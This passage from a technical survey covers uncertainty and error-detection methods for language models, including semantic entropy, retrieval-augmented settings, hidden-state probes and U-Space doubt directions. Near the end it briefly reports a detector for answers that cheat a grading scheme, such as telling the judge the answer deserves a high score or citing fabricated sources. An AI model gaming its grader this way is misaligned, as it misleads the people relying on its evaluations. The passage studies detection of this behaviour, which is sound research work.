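*Semantic entropy* counts meanings instead of wordings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, sample several answers and put two in the same cluster if each implies the other in the context of the question, according to a classifier trained on such implications. The probability of a meaning $c$ is the sum of the probabilities of the answers that express it, and semantic entropy is the entropy over meanings:

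$$\mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x) \ln p(c \mid x), \qquad p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

A simpler version needs no token probabilities. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, used it for GPT-4, whose probabilities were not available to them, and estimated $p(c \mid x)$ from how often each meaning occurred. Say a model answers the football question five times with "Spain", "Spain", "It's Spain", "the Spanish team" and "Argentina". Four answers mean one thing and the fifth another, so

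$$\mathrm{SE} = -(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) \approx 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50 \text{ nats}$$

Counting the exact wordings instead would give 1.33 nats, most of it from different ways of saying Spain.

Five samples give a coarse measurement. Five answers can be grouped into clusters in only seven ways, from all the same to all different, so the score has seven possible values and many questions will tie. The score also depends on which answers happen to be sampled. If the model gives "Argentina" 20% of the time, all five samples will miss it with probability $0.8^5$, or about one in three, and the score will be 0.

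Papers use the term "semantic entropy" for different quantities. Kuhn and colleagues estimate it as the plain average of $-\ln p(c \mid x)$ over the clusters they found, instead of the weighted sum above. They describe this as an unbiased estimate, but it counts a rare meaning as heavily as a common one. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 it gives 0.92, although the entropy of two meanings can't exceed $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Averaging over the five samples instead of the two clusters would give 0.50, the same as the weighted sum.

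The clustering can also be wrong. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 pairs by hand and found that the classifier was right on 93% of those from a trivia dataset and 96% of those from a conversational one. But for answers averaging more than 20 tokens, Duan and colleagues judged about 37% of its classifications undesirable. Long answers often agree only in part, which a yes-or-no test can't record.

Several scores therefore replace clusters with a graded similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair of answers. The *degree matrix* score is one minus the average similarity over all ordered pairs, including each answer with itself. If two answers in the football example have similarity 1 when they share a meaning and 0 when they don't, 17 of the 25 pairs have similarity 1, so the score is 1 − 17/25 = 0.32.

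*Eccentricity* treats the answers as points in a graph and uses eigenvectors of the similarity matrix, suitably normalised, to give each answer coordinates. The score is the overall distance of the answers from their common centre. If all similarities are 0 or 1 and the answers have $k$ distinct meanings, keeping $k$ eigenvectors gives a score of exactly $\sqrt{k-1}$, so a 4–1 split and a 3–2 split both score 1. Eccentricity can distinguish these splits only when some similarities lie between 0 and 1.

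*Kernel language entropy* turns the similarities into a matrix whose eigenvalues add up to 1 and computes their entropy. In the football example, dividing the 0-or-1 matrix by five gives eigenvalues of 0.8 and 0.2 (the rest are 0), so the entropy is 0.50 nats, the same as the semantic entropy. With graded similarities, two answers that partly agree add less entropy than two that contradict each other.

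All these scores belong to the question. If the user happened to receive "Argentina", the semantic entropy would still be 0.50, exactly as for someone who received "Spain". Vashurin and colleagues instead compare the one answer $y$ that the user receives with $M$ samples, and multiply the result by an uncertainty computed from its token probabilities, such as its perplexity:

$$U(y \mid x) = U_{\text{prob}}(y \mid x) \times \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(1 - g(y, s_i)\big)$$

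The second factor is 0.2 for "Spain" and 0.8 for "Argentina". In decision theory, this is the *Bayes risk* of an answer, meaning its expected loss. The loss here is how much the answer differs from another the model might have given. Minimum-Bayes-risk decoding picks the answer with the lowest risk, while the combined score applies the same risk to an answer already chosen. Vashurin and colleagues admit that multiplying the two factors is a heuristic, but adding them worked less well.

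None of these scores is consistently the best. Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for entropy over wordings, across 30 combinations of tasks and models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. But when Vashurin and colleagues tested three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on question answering, translation and summarisation, perplexity beat semantic entropy in all nine combinations of model and task. On Llama 3.1 8B's answers to questions, the PRR was 0.53 for perplexity and 0.40 for semantic entropy. Multiplying perplexity by the Bayes risk raised the PRR to 0.57, and the product beat perplexity alone in eight of the nine combinations.

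The two results don't directly contradict each other, because entropy over sampled wordings is a weaker baseline than the perplexity of the answer itself. But *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that the degree matrix and a related score performed best overall among 21 methods on Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3, while the degree matrix did worse than perplexity in every combination Vashurin and colleagues tested. Ou and colleagues report that the results depend on the task and on whether the model reasons before answering, so a developer has to test the methods on the intended use.

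### Asking the model

A model can also rate its own answer. For *stated confidence*, the model writes a number between 0 and 1 when prompted. For *P(True)*, the model is shown the question and the proposed answer, usually with other sampled answers, and asked whether the proposed answer is true. The score uses the probability that the next token is "True", so it can vary smoothly even if the model would always output the same word.

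Farquhar and colleagues found that P(True) had an AUROC of 0.698, far below that of semantic entropy, even though the P(True) prompt contained a few labelled examples from the task. P(True) improved with model size, and they expect it to become more competitive for very capable models on familiar subjects.

Setting a reliable threshold on stated confidence is difficult. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues tested thresholds meant to catch a target share of Llama-3-8B's errors. With stated confidence, the share caught differed from the target by 0.17 on average, even when the calibration questions came from the same trivia dataset as the test questions. Models may favour a few round numbers, in which case a small change in the threshold accepts or rejects many answers at once. With P(True), the difference was only 0.04 under the same conditions, but 0.26 when the threshold was set using mathematics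 problems.

### Checking the answer against the passage

In contextual question answering, evaluators can compare the answer with the passage. *MiniCheck* is a small model trained to decide whether a text supports a claim. Given the passage, the question and the answer, it returns a number between 0 and 1 for how well the passage supports the answer. A *judge model* is a general language model prompted to do the same job without special training.

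Unlike the other scores, these checks don't measure the answering model's uncertainty. They would give "Spain" the same result whether the model was sure or guessing. This can help catch errors, because a separate checker may not share the answering model's false beliefs. But the checker can misread the passage, and a statement the passage supports isn't necessarily a correct answer. For example, "Argentina reached the final" follows from the passage but doesn't say who the champions are.

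The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need, mostly because of sampling. Bakman and colleagues drew five extra answers per question, and Farquhar and colleagues drew ten, so the model generated several times as much text as the user reads.

| Score | Needs from the answering model | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | None |
| MARS | Token probabilities | One run of a helper with 110 million parameters |
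| Entropy | Token probabilities | Several more answers |
| SAR | Token probabilities | Several more answers; similarity model for each token and each pair of answers |
| Semantic entropy | Text, and token probabilities in the original version | Several more answers; classifier on pairs of answers |
| Degree matrix, eccentricity, kernel language entropy | Text | Several more answers; similarity of each pair |
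| Perplexity times Bayes risk | Token probabilities | Several more answers; similarity of each to the main answer |
| P(True) | Probability of one token | One short run, plus any alternative answers in the prompt |
| Stated confidence | Text | One short run |
| MiniCheck | Text | One run of a small checker |
| Judge model | Text | One run of a large model |

### Confident errors and harmless disagreement

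A model trained before the 2026 final will probably answer "Argentina" five times out of five if asked who the world champions are without being given the passage. The semantic entropy, degree matrix score, eccentricity and Bayes risk are then all 0, and so is the combined score, which multiplies the Bayes risk by perplexity. Perplexity will be close to its minimum of 1, and asking the model whether "Argentina" is true relies on the same outdated knowledge. If the model had the passage and still answered "Argentina" every time, the sampling scores would again be 0, but MiniCheck would have a good chance of detecting the error.

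Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only *confabulations*, wrong answers that vary with irrelevant details such as the random seed, and not errors a model has learned and repeats. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) gives the theoretical reason for this limit. Under the textbook decomposition, the semantic entropy of a single model is the aleatoric part of its uncertainty about meaning, while the epistemic part depends on how much other plausible models would disagree. If two equally likely versions of a model are certain of opposite answers, someone with access to only one of them would measure an entropy of 0.

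Semantic entropy can still catch errors caused by missing knowledge because trained models often spread their probability over several answers when they haven't learned the right one. The formula for semantic entropy doesn't guarantee that they will.

Semantic entropy can also be high when the answers are correct. This can happen when a question has several valid answers. If five samples each give the first Harry Potter film's release date in a different country, semantic entropy reaches its maximum for five samples, 1.61 nats, and every answer may be correct. A strict clustering test can also separate answers that hardly disagree. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. One sample gave the year 1998 and two gave 1 October 1998. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the test put the answers in different clusters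 and the method flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation.

Scores based on wording give false alarms more often than scores based on meaning, because differences in phrasing raise them. Liang and colleagues describe an opinion question for which a small Qwen model spread its token probabilities over many phrasings, although all its answers took the same position. Clustering answers by meaning removes these false alarms, but it doesn't distinguish an ambiguous question from one the model doesn't know how to answer.

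The instructions in a prompt can also affect the scores. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues told Llama-3-8B to be confident and avoid hesitation, and gave GPT-4o-mini a similar instruction found by an automated search. The PRR of many scores fell. Probability-based scores on GPT-4o-mini fell most, and scores based on agreement fell less. Typing errors and earlier conversation turns had little effect on most methods. An operator who tells a chatbot to sound decisive may therefore weaken the system's error detection without noticing.

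### What a passage changes

Farquhar and colleagues ran their question-answering tests without passages in the prompt. *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) examines what happens to such scores in *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), where a search system finds a passage and adds it to the prompt. The researchers sampled ten answers per question from two older models, Llama2-chat 7B and Mistral-7B.

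Adding any passage, even one chosen to be irrelevant, lowered the average uncertainty. On PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying fame, Mistral's average uncertainty, measured by eccentricity, was 0.68 without a passage, 0.04 with the right passage and 0.03 with an irrelevant one. The irrelevant passages made the samples agree more but didn't make the answers more accurate.

Soudani and colleagues then set out five conditions, which they call axioms, for how a good score should react when a passage joins the prompt. They assume that the passage is correct and doesn't contradict itself. The axioms for changed answers follow from the requirement that wrong answers should score higher than right ones, and the other three rest on intuition. For semantic entropy with Llama2-chat on PopQA, the averages moved as follows:

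| Effect of the passage | Uncertainty should | Average before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Answer stays the same, passage supports it | fall | 3.79 → 3.16 |
| Answer stays the same, passage contradicts it | rise | 4.10 → 3.38 |
| Answer changes from a contradicted to a supported one | fall | 5.09 → 3.01 |
| Answer changes from a supported to a contradicted one | rise | 4.19 → 3.41 |
| Answer stays the same, passage is irrelevant | stay about the same | 3.90 → 4.32 |

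(These values exceed $\ln 10$, or 2.30, the highest possible entropy over ten samples, because Soudani and colleagues use the average over clusters.)

An uncertainty score that drops whenever the prompt contains a passage will meet the two conditions that require a fall and fail the two that require a rise. The first four rows show this pattern, and the other scores they tested largely share it. The fourth case is the most worrying, because the uncertainty falls even though the passage leads the model from a right answer to a wrong one.

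Across all questions, semantic entropy fell from 4.86 to 4.37 when the passage was irrelevant, but it rose where the answer stayed the same, as the last row shows. The overall fall must therefore come from questions where the irrelevant passage changed the answer, which is where a user would want a warning.

Soudani and colleagues sorted answers into the first four rows without having anyone read the passages. They counted an answer as supported if it exactly matched the reference answer and as contradicted otherwise, so a correct answer in different words went into the wrong row. When they used an entailment classifier on the passage instead, the estimates again failed the conditions that require uncertainty to rise.

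Failing an axiom doesn't necessarily make a score worse at ranking, because an equal drop for all answers doesn't change their order. With the passage in the prompt, wrong answers in the table still average about 3.4 and right ones 3.0 to 3.2. A fixed threshold is affected much more. A threshold of 3.5, chosen for questions without passages, would reject the average answer in each of the first four rows, but once the passages were added it would accept all four averages, for both right and wrong answers. However, Soudani and colleagues found that AUROC often fell too, except when the model received the right passage.

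They propose a correction that multiplies the original score $U$ by a factor depending on the passage:

$$U' = \big(1.20 - 0.05\,E - 0.05\,R_1 - 0.90\,R_2\big)\, U$$

Here $E$ measures whether the answers with and without the passage agree. $R_1$ is MiniCheck's rating of how well the passage supports the answer given without it, and $R_2$ is the same rating for the answer given with it. The coefficients were chosen using 300 labelled questions per dataset. When the answer doesn't change, its uncertainty is multiplied by 0.20 if the passage fully supports it and by 1.15 if the passage doesn't support it.

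The correction raised the AUROC of semantic entropy on Llama2-chat from 0.67 to 0.76 on questions from Google searches, from 0.73 to 0.80 on trivia and from 0.64 to 0.72 on PopQA. Soudani and colleagues take this as support for the axioms, since more cases met most of them after the correction. But the share that met the second axiom, which covers answers that stay the same even though the passage contradicts them, didn't rise on the search questions or on PopQA. The correction puts 0.90 of its weight on $R_2$, so it depends almost entirely on MiniCheck's assessment of the final answer, and the gain probably comes more from that outside check than from the axioms.

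Another version of the correction replaces the outside checker with a measure of how far the passage shifts the model's next-token probabilities at each token of the answer. It counts tokens with a large shift as evidence of support. This version slightly lowered the AUROC of semantic entropy on all three datasets. A passage can change an answer greatly without making it correct, as the irrelevant passages did.

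## What hidden states reveal about errors

When a model gives the same wrong answer every time and assigns a high probability to every word, its output shows almost no sign of the error. Its hidden states may still differ from those it produces when it answers correctly. If they do, a probe can learn the difference from labelled examples. Once trained, the probe needs only the hidden states, which the model computes anyway.

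The hidden state can't contain less information than the output, because the model computes the output from it. Liang and colleagues describe a chain in which attention and feed-forward updates add up to the hidden state, the hidden state determines the token probabilities, and the probabilities of the possible answers determine the probabilities of their meanings. Each step can lose information but not add any, so a score computed from meanings can't recover a difference that an earlier step erased. This loss matters for error detection only if the lost information is related to errors.

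The step from the last hidden state to the next-token probabilities loses little information. The rescaling before the output matrix $W$ removes the state's length, and softmax ignores any constant added to all the token scores. $W$ has far more rows than columns, so if its columns are independent, as researchers often assume, the full list of probabilities determines nearly everything else about the state. An uncertainty score that keeps only the entropy of that list, or the probability of one token, discards much more. A probe on the last layer therefore mostly makes information in the full probabilities easier to access, while a probe on a middle layer can also use information that later layers overwrite.

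### How researchers train a correctness probe

To train a correctness probe, researchers let the model answer a set of questions, label each answer right or wrong, and save the hidden state at one layer and one token, often the last token of the answer. They then fit a logistic regression, which turns a linear reading of the state into a probability:

$$p(\text{wrong} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

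Training sets $w$ and $b$ to the values that make the observed labels most probable. If a hidden state has 4,000 entries and there are only 256 labelled answers, some linear probe will almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore penalise large weights or stop training early, and they test the probe on questions that weren't used to train it.

One of the best-known early probes is SAPLMA (statement accuracy prediction based on language model activations), which Azaria and Mitchell introduced in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). This small network, with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, predicts from a hidden state whether a statement is true. Despite the paper's title, the probe's training labels record whether the statement is true, not whether the model treats it as true. Later researchers trained the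 same network on models' own answers, and it also serves as a baseline for contextual question answering.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained a predictor of the "probability that I know", or P(IK). It uses only the question to estimate how likely the model is to answer correctly. The training data include several sampled answers per question, so if the model answers a question correctly six times out of ten, training moves the estimate toward 0.6. P(IK) can show a user that a question is hard for the model, but it can't distinguish correct from incorrect answers to the same question.

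*Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen, Han and colleagues, 2024) trains probes on semantic entropy instead of correctness labels. Researchers sample several answers to each training question, compute their semantic entropy, and fit a linear probe to predict from one hidden state whether that entropy is high or low. Once trained, the probe needs no sampling. But if the model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, the training label is "low", so a probe that learned its labels perfectly would miss the same confident errors as semantic entropy.

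### How much the hidden state adds

Comparisons between a trained probe and an untrained score such as entropy are hard to interpret, because the probe may win only through its training. Liang and colleagues instead trained probes at every step of the chain. They used 3,000 questions from each of three datasets: TriviaQA, PopQA, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Each model answered every question once with greedy decoding and 20 more times with sampling. The probes then received four sets of inputs, each containing the previous one:

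- eight numbers about the meanings of the answers, such as their semantic entropy and the share of the largest cluster
- ten more numbers from the token probabilities of the greedy answer, such as its average entropy
- the hidden state of the answer's last token at layer 17, compressed to 128 numbers for Qwen and 512 for Llama
- statistics about attention and the size of each layer's update, also compressed

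The AUROC for predicting wrong answers was:

| Model and dataset | Sampled meanings | With token probabilities | With hidden state | With attention and updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.871 | 0.884 | 0.908 | 0.910 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, PopQA | 0.922 | 0.929 | 0.965 | 0.960 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MMLU | 0.796 | 0.803 | 0.807 | 0.807 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TriviaQA | 0.882 | 0.894 | 0.899 | 0.900 |
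| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, PopQA | 0.893 | 0.899 | 0.907 | 0.913 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MMLU | 0.768 | 0.773 | 0.774 | 0.775 |

The gains look small partly because AUROC is already high. Qwen's hidden state cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs by about a fifth on TriviaQA, from 11.6% to 9.2%, and by half on PopQA, from 7.1% to 3.5%.

The other models gained much less. On TriviaQA, adding the hidden state raised AUROC by 0.005 for Llama and by 0.004 for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has not been trained to follow instructions. Gains this small are hard to distinguish from noise. For Qwen on PopQA, adding attention statistics to the inputs lowered AUROC by 0.005. Extra inputs can't reduce the information available, so the probe must have used them poorly. Liang and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may change how information about correctness is spread across the hidden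 state, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is also instruction-tuned and shows no comparable gain.

On MMLU, the hidden state added almost nothing for any model. The answer is a single letter, so variations in wording can't distort the scores, and the probabilities of the four letters already summarise the model's choice well.

The hidden state can also help more with some errors than the average gain suggests. Liang and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct while discarding more and more of the questions on which its token probabilities were low. The area under the precision-recall curve fell at every step. Part of this drop was expected, because the area depends on the error rate and confident answers contain fewer errors. But the gain from the hidden state was largest among confident errors, where scores based on the output provide the least information.

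The hidden state could carry this extra information in a part that the output layer barely uses. To test this, Liang and colleagues split the state in two. One part covers the directions that strongly affect the token scores. The other covers the remaining 145 of Qwen's 3,584 dimensions, which affect the scores only weakly but hold 22% of the state's squared length. A probe on the weak part alone predicted errors well, but a probe on the whole state was barely better than one on the strong part, so the weak part mostly duplicates information that the output layer can express. This fits the argument that summarising the probabilities loses more of the information than computing them does.

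Each set of inputs contains the previous one, so the probe that used the hidden state also used the results of 20 sampled answers. The experiment doesn't measure how well a probe works with the hidden state alone, which is what a developer who wants to avoid sampling needs to know.

### Simple probes do well on familiar questions

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, tested probes that need only one greedy answer. They compared 19 sets of inputs on five Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Three of their seven datasets contain factual questions with short answers, two contain yes-or-no questions, and two contain multiple-choice questions.

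When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, Srey and colleagues found that linear probes on the hidden state of the last token, or on the average over all tokens, were among the best for every model. So were probes on simple attention statistics, which researchers also use to check whether an answer is grounded in a passage. More elaborate inputs, such as measures of how the hidden state moves from layer to layer and how far it lies from typical states, had no consistent advantage. Combining the hidden states of all layers did not always help, but adding the probabilities of the output tokens reliably did.

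More complex probes did not help much either. On Qwen-3-8B, small neural networks improved results for weak inputs, such as single numbers, but hardly at all for hidden states. When the test questions came from a different dataset, the more complex probes generally did worse than linear ones.

Srey and colleagues also varied the number of labelled answers for Qwen-3-8B. The average AUROC reached a useful level with 128 to 256 answers, few enough for a developer to label by hand. Further labels brought only modest gains for strong inputs such as the last token's hidden state.

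The instructions in the prompt affected the probes more than the answers. Srey and colleagues had Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B answer multiple-choice questions with no reasoning, with a one-sentence explanation, or with long reasoning. Reasoning did not make the models less accurate, but the probes generally performed worst with the one-sentence explanation and recovered only partly with long reasoning. The researchers suspect that short explanations consist largely of stock phrases with little information about correctness. An operator who changes a chatbot's answer format should retest its error detector, even if the answers are as good as before.

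Probes also had a higher AUROC with labels from a judge model than with labels based on word overlap. Srey and colleagues warn, however, that these scores measure agreement with the chosen labelling method. The judge agreed closely but not perfectly with human graders.

### What happens on unfamiliar questions

The same probes did much worse when Srey and colleagues trained them on one dataset and tested them on another, especially when the kind of question also changed. Hidden states and attention statistics lost much of their advantage as inputs. Probes kept more of their accuracy with more compact inputs, such as the ten highest next-token probabilities or a measure of how much the internal states vary.

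Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, found a similar drop in larger models that reason before they answer. They used four benchmarks, which cover trivia, olympiad mathematics, and two sets of exam questions across many fields. They trained linear probes on 256 labelled responses from one benchmark, used another 256 to choose the settings, and then tested each probe on the other three benchmarks. For Gemma 4 31B, the AUROC averaged over the four training benchmarks was 0.81 on the benchmark used for training and 0.65 on the others.

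Even these figures overstate the probes' performance, because wrong answers tend to come with longer reasoning and a probe can score well partly by tracking length. Braun and colleagues controlled for length by sorting the responses into ten groups by number of tokens, computing the AUROC within each group and averaging. For a probe trained on Gemma 4's trivia answers and tested on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, this lowered the AUROC from 0.71, which would suggest successful transfer, to 0.46, slightly worse than chance. On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the probe's length-controlled AUROC was 0.38, so it tended to assign higher uncertainty to right answers than to wrong ones.

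A toy example shows how a probe can be perfect on one dataset and useless on the next. Suppose a hidden state has only two entries. Let $e$ be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and let $s$ be a number that depends on the subject of the question:

$$h = (5s + e,\; s)$$

Suppose a hidden state is $h = (5s + e, s)$, where $s$ depends on the subject and $e$ is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. A change of subject can shift the first entry much more than an error does. Training can find the probe $w = (1, -5)$, which cancels the subject exactly, since $w \cdot h = 5s + e - 5s = e$. If the second entry is only half as sensitive to the subject in a new dataset, so that it equals $0.5s$, the same probe gives $2.5s + e$, and differences between subjects can obscure the errors.

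A simpler method subtracts the average hidden state of the right answers from that of the wrong ones and uses the result as the direction. If errors are equally common in all subjects, this gives $v = (1, 0)$ in the example. The score is then $5s + e$ on both datasets, so the method is mediocre on the first dataset but no worse on the second. Braun and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. On new benchmarks, before controlling for length, trained linear probes and small neural networks lost 10 to 22 points of AUROC on a 100-point scale, while the difference of averages lost 1 to 4 points.

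Srey and colleagues also tested a harder form of transfer by training probes on all seven of their datasets and applying them to individual claims in longer texts. Qwen-3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote these texts about people, books, cities and other subjects, and the probes were not trained on labelled claims from such texts. The probes were among the best methods on average for Qwen, but scores that need no training were often as good or better for Gemma and Llama. The results were modest overall, and the probes were close to chance for some combinations of input and subject.

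Researchers have also had one model read another model's claims, then probed the reader's hidden states. The results suggest that the probed model doesn't have to be the one that wrote the text, which would be useful for commercial models whose hidden states users can't see. They also mean that a probe may partly detect features of the claim rather than the writer's doubt. For example, claims about obscure people are more often wrong whichever model makes them.

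### U-Space builds directions from words of doubt

Labelled answers may tie a probe to one dataset, so Braun and colleagues start instead from words that express doubt or certainty. They took 61 doubt words, such as "unclear" and "dubious", and 348 certainty words, such as "unquestionably", from published lists. They sorted the words into four categories (ambiguity, missing information, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty) and kept those that are a single token for the model being studied.

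For each word, they look for the direction in a middle layer that makes the model more likely to output that word. This requires an estimate of how a small change in the hidden state at layer $\ell$ affects the hidden states at the last layer $L$, for the same token $t$ and later tokens $t'$. An existing technique, the J-lens, averages this effect over ordinary text:

$$\bar{J}_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad g_a = \bar{J}_\ell^{\top} W^{\top} e_a$$

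Here $e_a$ picks out the word $a$ in the vocabulary, and $g_a$ is the direction for that word (this again leaves out a rescaling before the output step). If the later layers behaved linearly, $g_a \cdot h$ would approximate the word's final score. About 100 ordinary passages are enough to estimate $\bar{J}_\ell$ once for each model.

Within each category, Braun and colleagues average the directions of the doubt words and those of the certainty words, scale both averages to length 1, and subtract the certainty average from the doubt average. This removes what the two groups of words have in common. They then make the four resulting directions perpendicular to each other. These directions span the *U-Space*.

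To score a response, they take the hidden state two thirds of the way through the layers, at the token that marks the end of the model's reasoning. Let $\alpha$ be the four readings of that state along the U-Space directions. The alignment with doubt is

$$A = \big\|\,\mathrm{softplus}(2\alpha / \|\alpha\|)\,\big\|, \qquad \mathrm{softplus}(z) = \ln(1 + e^z)$$

Four equal positive readings give $A = 2.63$, and four equal negative readings give 0.63. Softplus keeps every term positive, so strong certainty in one category can't cancel doubt in another. Dividing by $\|\alpha\|$, however, removes the overall strength of the readings, so a state with faint traces of doubt gets the same value as one with strong traces in the same proportions.

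The final score multiplies $A$ by the average entropy of the next-token distribution during the reasoning. With length controlled, the average AUROC over the four benchmarks was:

| Method | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 27B | Magistral Small 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, trained on the same benchmark | 0.771 | 0.756 | 0.720 |
| Linear probe, trained on another benchmark | 0.591 | 0.616 | 0.635 |
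| Difference of averages, from another benchmark | 0.673 | 0.631 | 0.624 |
| Average token entropy | 0.661 | 0.689 | 0.626 |
| Alignment $A$ alone | 0.663 | 0.667 | 0.676 |
| U-Space score ($A$ times entropy) | 0.684 | 0.710 | 0.683 |

A probe trained on a few hundred labelled answers to the relevant kind of question beats the U-Space score on all three models, so it is the better choice for developers who have such labels. For those who don't, a probe trained on other kinds of questions is a poor substitute, since on Gemma and Qwen it did worse than token entropy, which needs no training or access to hidden states. The rows for trained methods come from one run, and the others are averages of three runs.

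The hidden-state factor in the U-Space score is no better than entropy on average for Gemma and Qwen, but the full score, which is the product of two factors, beats each factor alone on every model. The two factors must contain partly different information about errors, as Srey and colleagues also found when they added token probabilities to hidden states. The advantage is less consistent when length is not controlled for. In that setting, the U-Space score had an AUROC of 0.657 on Magistral, lower than the 0.678 from counting the tokens in the response.

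Braun and colleagues tested whether length alone could change the alignment $A$. They asked Gemma 4 short factual questions, such as the colour of snow, and filled its reasoning with counting from 1 to as high as 20,000, keeping the final answer the same. Summed token scores rose with every added number, while averaged scores fell toward the low value typical of counting. The alignment changed modestly at first, then levelled off.

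The U-Space score can flag errors even when the reasoning contains no explicit doubt. About 77% of Gemma's reasoning texts contained no words of doubt, and the score did as well on these as on the full set, although entropy contributes to that result. Counting words of doubt in the reasoning gave a length-controlled AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.59.

### Several kinds of doubt

Since the U-Space categories come from word lists, they might not match any distinctions the model makes. Braun and colleagues checked this on Qwen3.5 with pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and contain no words of doubt. In one pair, a tag gives a kitten's weight as 9 kilograms in one prompt and 4 in the other. They averaged the difference between hidden states over twelve pairs per category, then used the J-lens to see which words that difference promotes. Among about 248,000 tokens, "ambiguous" ranked second for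 ambiguity and "controversial" ranked second for conflicting evidence. Missing information promoted words for "cannot" in several languages. For the kitten and similar pairs, "dubious" ranked first.

The directions for ambiguity, conflicting evidence and missing information have cosines of 0.51 to 0.65 with each other, so they overlap substantially but are far from identical. A probe for uncertainty in general may therefore respond mainly to whichever kind is most common in its training data. This may be another reason why probes trained on different datasets disagree.

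Such directions can be mislabelled. The direction from the kitten pairs also promoted "weird", "bizarre" and "prank", so it may respond to strange prompts as much as to doubt. Braun and colleagues had the same problem when they used a similar method to detect answers that cheat a grading scheme. Their direction separated cheating from honest answers with an AUROC of at least 0.90 on all three models. It worked best on cheats that look absurd, such as telling the judge that the answer deserves a high score, and worst on those that read like ordinary text, such as plausible fabricated citations. They conclude that it detects absurdity and pretence rather than an intention to cheat.

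The U-Space can also assign a mix of uncertainty categories to every token, which could help a reader see where the model's doubt comes from. When asked whether Hamlet was left-handed and loved Ophelia, Qwen3.5 answered that Shakespeare never specifies Hamlet's handedness. The readout at "specifies" was mostly missing information, which fits the answer. A few words later, the readout at "play" was ambiguity, for no obvious reason. The mix shows each category's share but not the total amount of uncertainty, so a token with almost no uncertainty still gets a full set of shares.

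### Does the model use what probes read?

A probe can detect errors using information that doesn't affect the model's answer. In the toy example, the best probe is $w = (1, -5)$, which is 79 degrees from $v = (1, 0)$, the direction in which an error moves the hidden state. A researcher who pushed the hidden state along $w$ to try to make the model behave as it does when it makes an error would mostly change the second entry, which depends only on the subject. The best direction for detecting errors can therefore be a bad one for changing behaviour, so a failed attempt to steer with a probe doesn't prove that the model doesn't use its own uncertainty.

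The U-Space directions are better candidates for such a test, because their construction starts from effects on the output. Braun and colleagues add a multiple of one direction $u_c$ to the hidden states in several layers, in proportion to the length of each state:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \lambda\,\|h\|\,u_c$$

In examples from Braun and colleagues, changing only the hidden states of the prompt made a model respond hesitantly to simple questions. Shifting the hidden states along the ambiguity direction partway through its reasoning made it less confident in that part. They take this as causal evidence that the directions influence behaviour.

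The method selects hidden-state directions that raise the scores of words such as "unclear" and lower those of words such as "unquestionably", for the current token and for later ones. Pushing the model along these directions should therefore make it write hesitantly, even if it never uses them when it is unsure of an answer. The intervention shows that the directions can produce expressions of doubt, but not that they normally do so when the model is unsure about a hard question.

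*Causal tracing* comes closer to answering that question because it uses only hidden states that occur naturally. Researchers run the model on a question it can answer and on one it can't, then copy the hidden state at one layer and token from one run into the other. They can then track both the model's answer and a probe's estimate of the probability that the model knows the answer. If copying a state lowers the estimate and makes the model decline or hedge, the two probably depend on the same information. If the estimate falls but the model answers as confidently as before, the probe is reading information that the model doesn't use to decide how to answer.

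Some evidence suggests that models act on more than their token probabilities. Braun and colleagues cite *Causal evidence that language models use confidence to drive behaviour* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), which found that the confidence a model expresses in words helps predict when it declines to answer, independently of the confidence in its output probabilities. That prediction alone doesn't show which hidden states are responsible.

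## Epistemic uncertainty as a gap between hidden states

A correctness probe learns whatever separates right answers from wrong ones in its training data, and researchers have no theory of what that should be. Bakman and colleagues instead start from a definition of epistemic uncertainty and use it to derive which differences between hidden states an error detector should measure.

### Splitting the cross-entropy

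Suppose a model has read a prompt and written part of an answer. Let $P(y)$ be the probability it gives to each possible next token $y$. Let $P^*(y)$ be the true distribution, the one a model with no gaps in its knowledge or training would produce. Bakman and colleagues define total uncertainty as the cross-entropy between the two, which splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_y P^*(y)\ln P(y) \;=\; \underbrace{H(P^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(P^*\,\|\,P)}_{\text{epistemic}}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P^*\,\|\,P) = \sum_y P^*(y)\ln\frac{P^*(y)}{P(y)}$$

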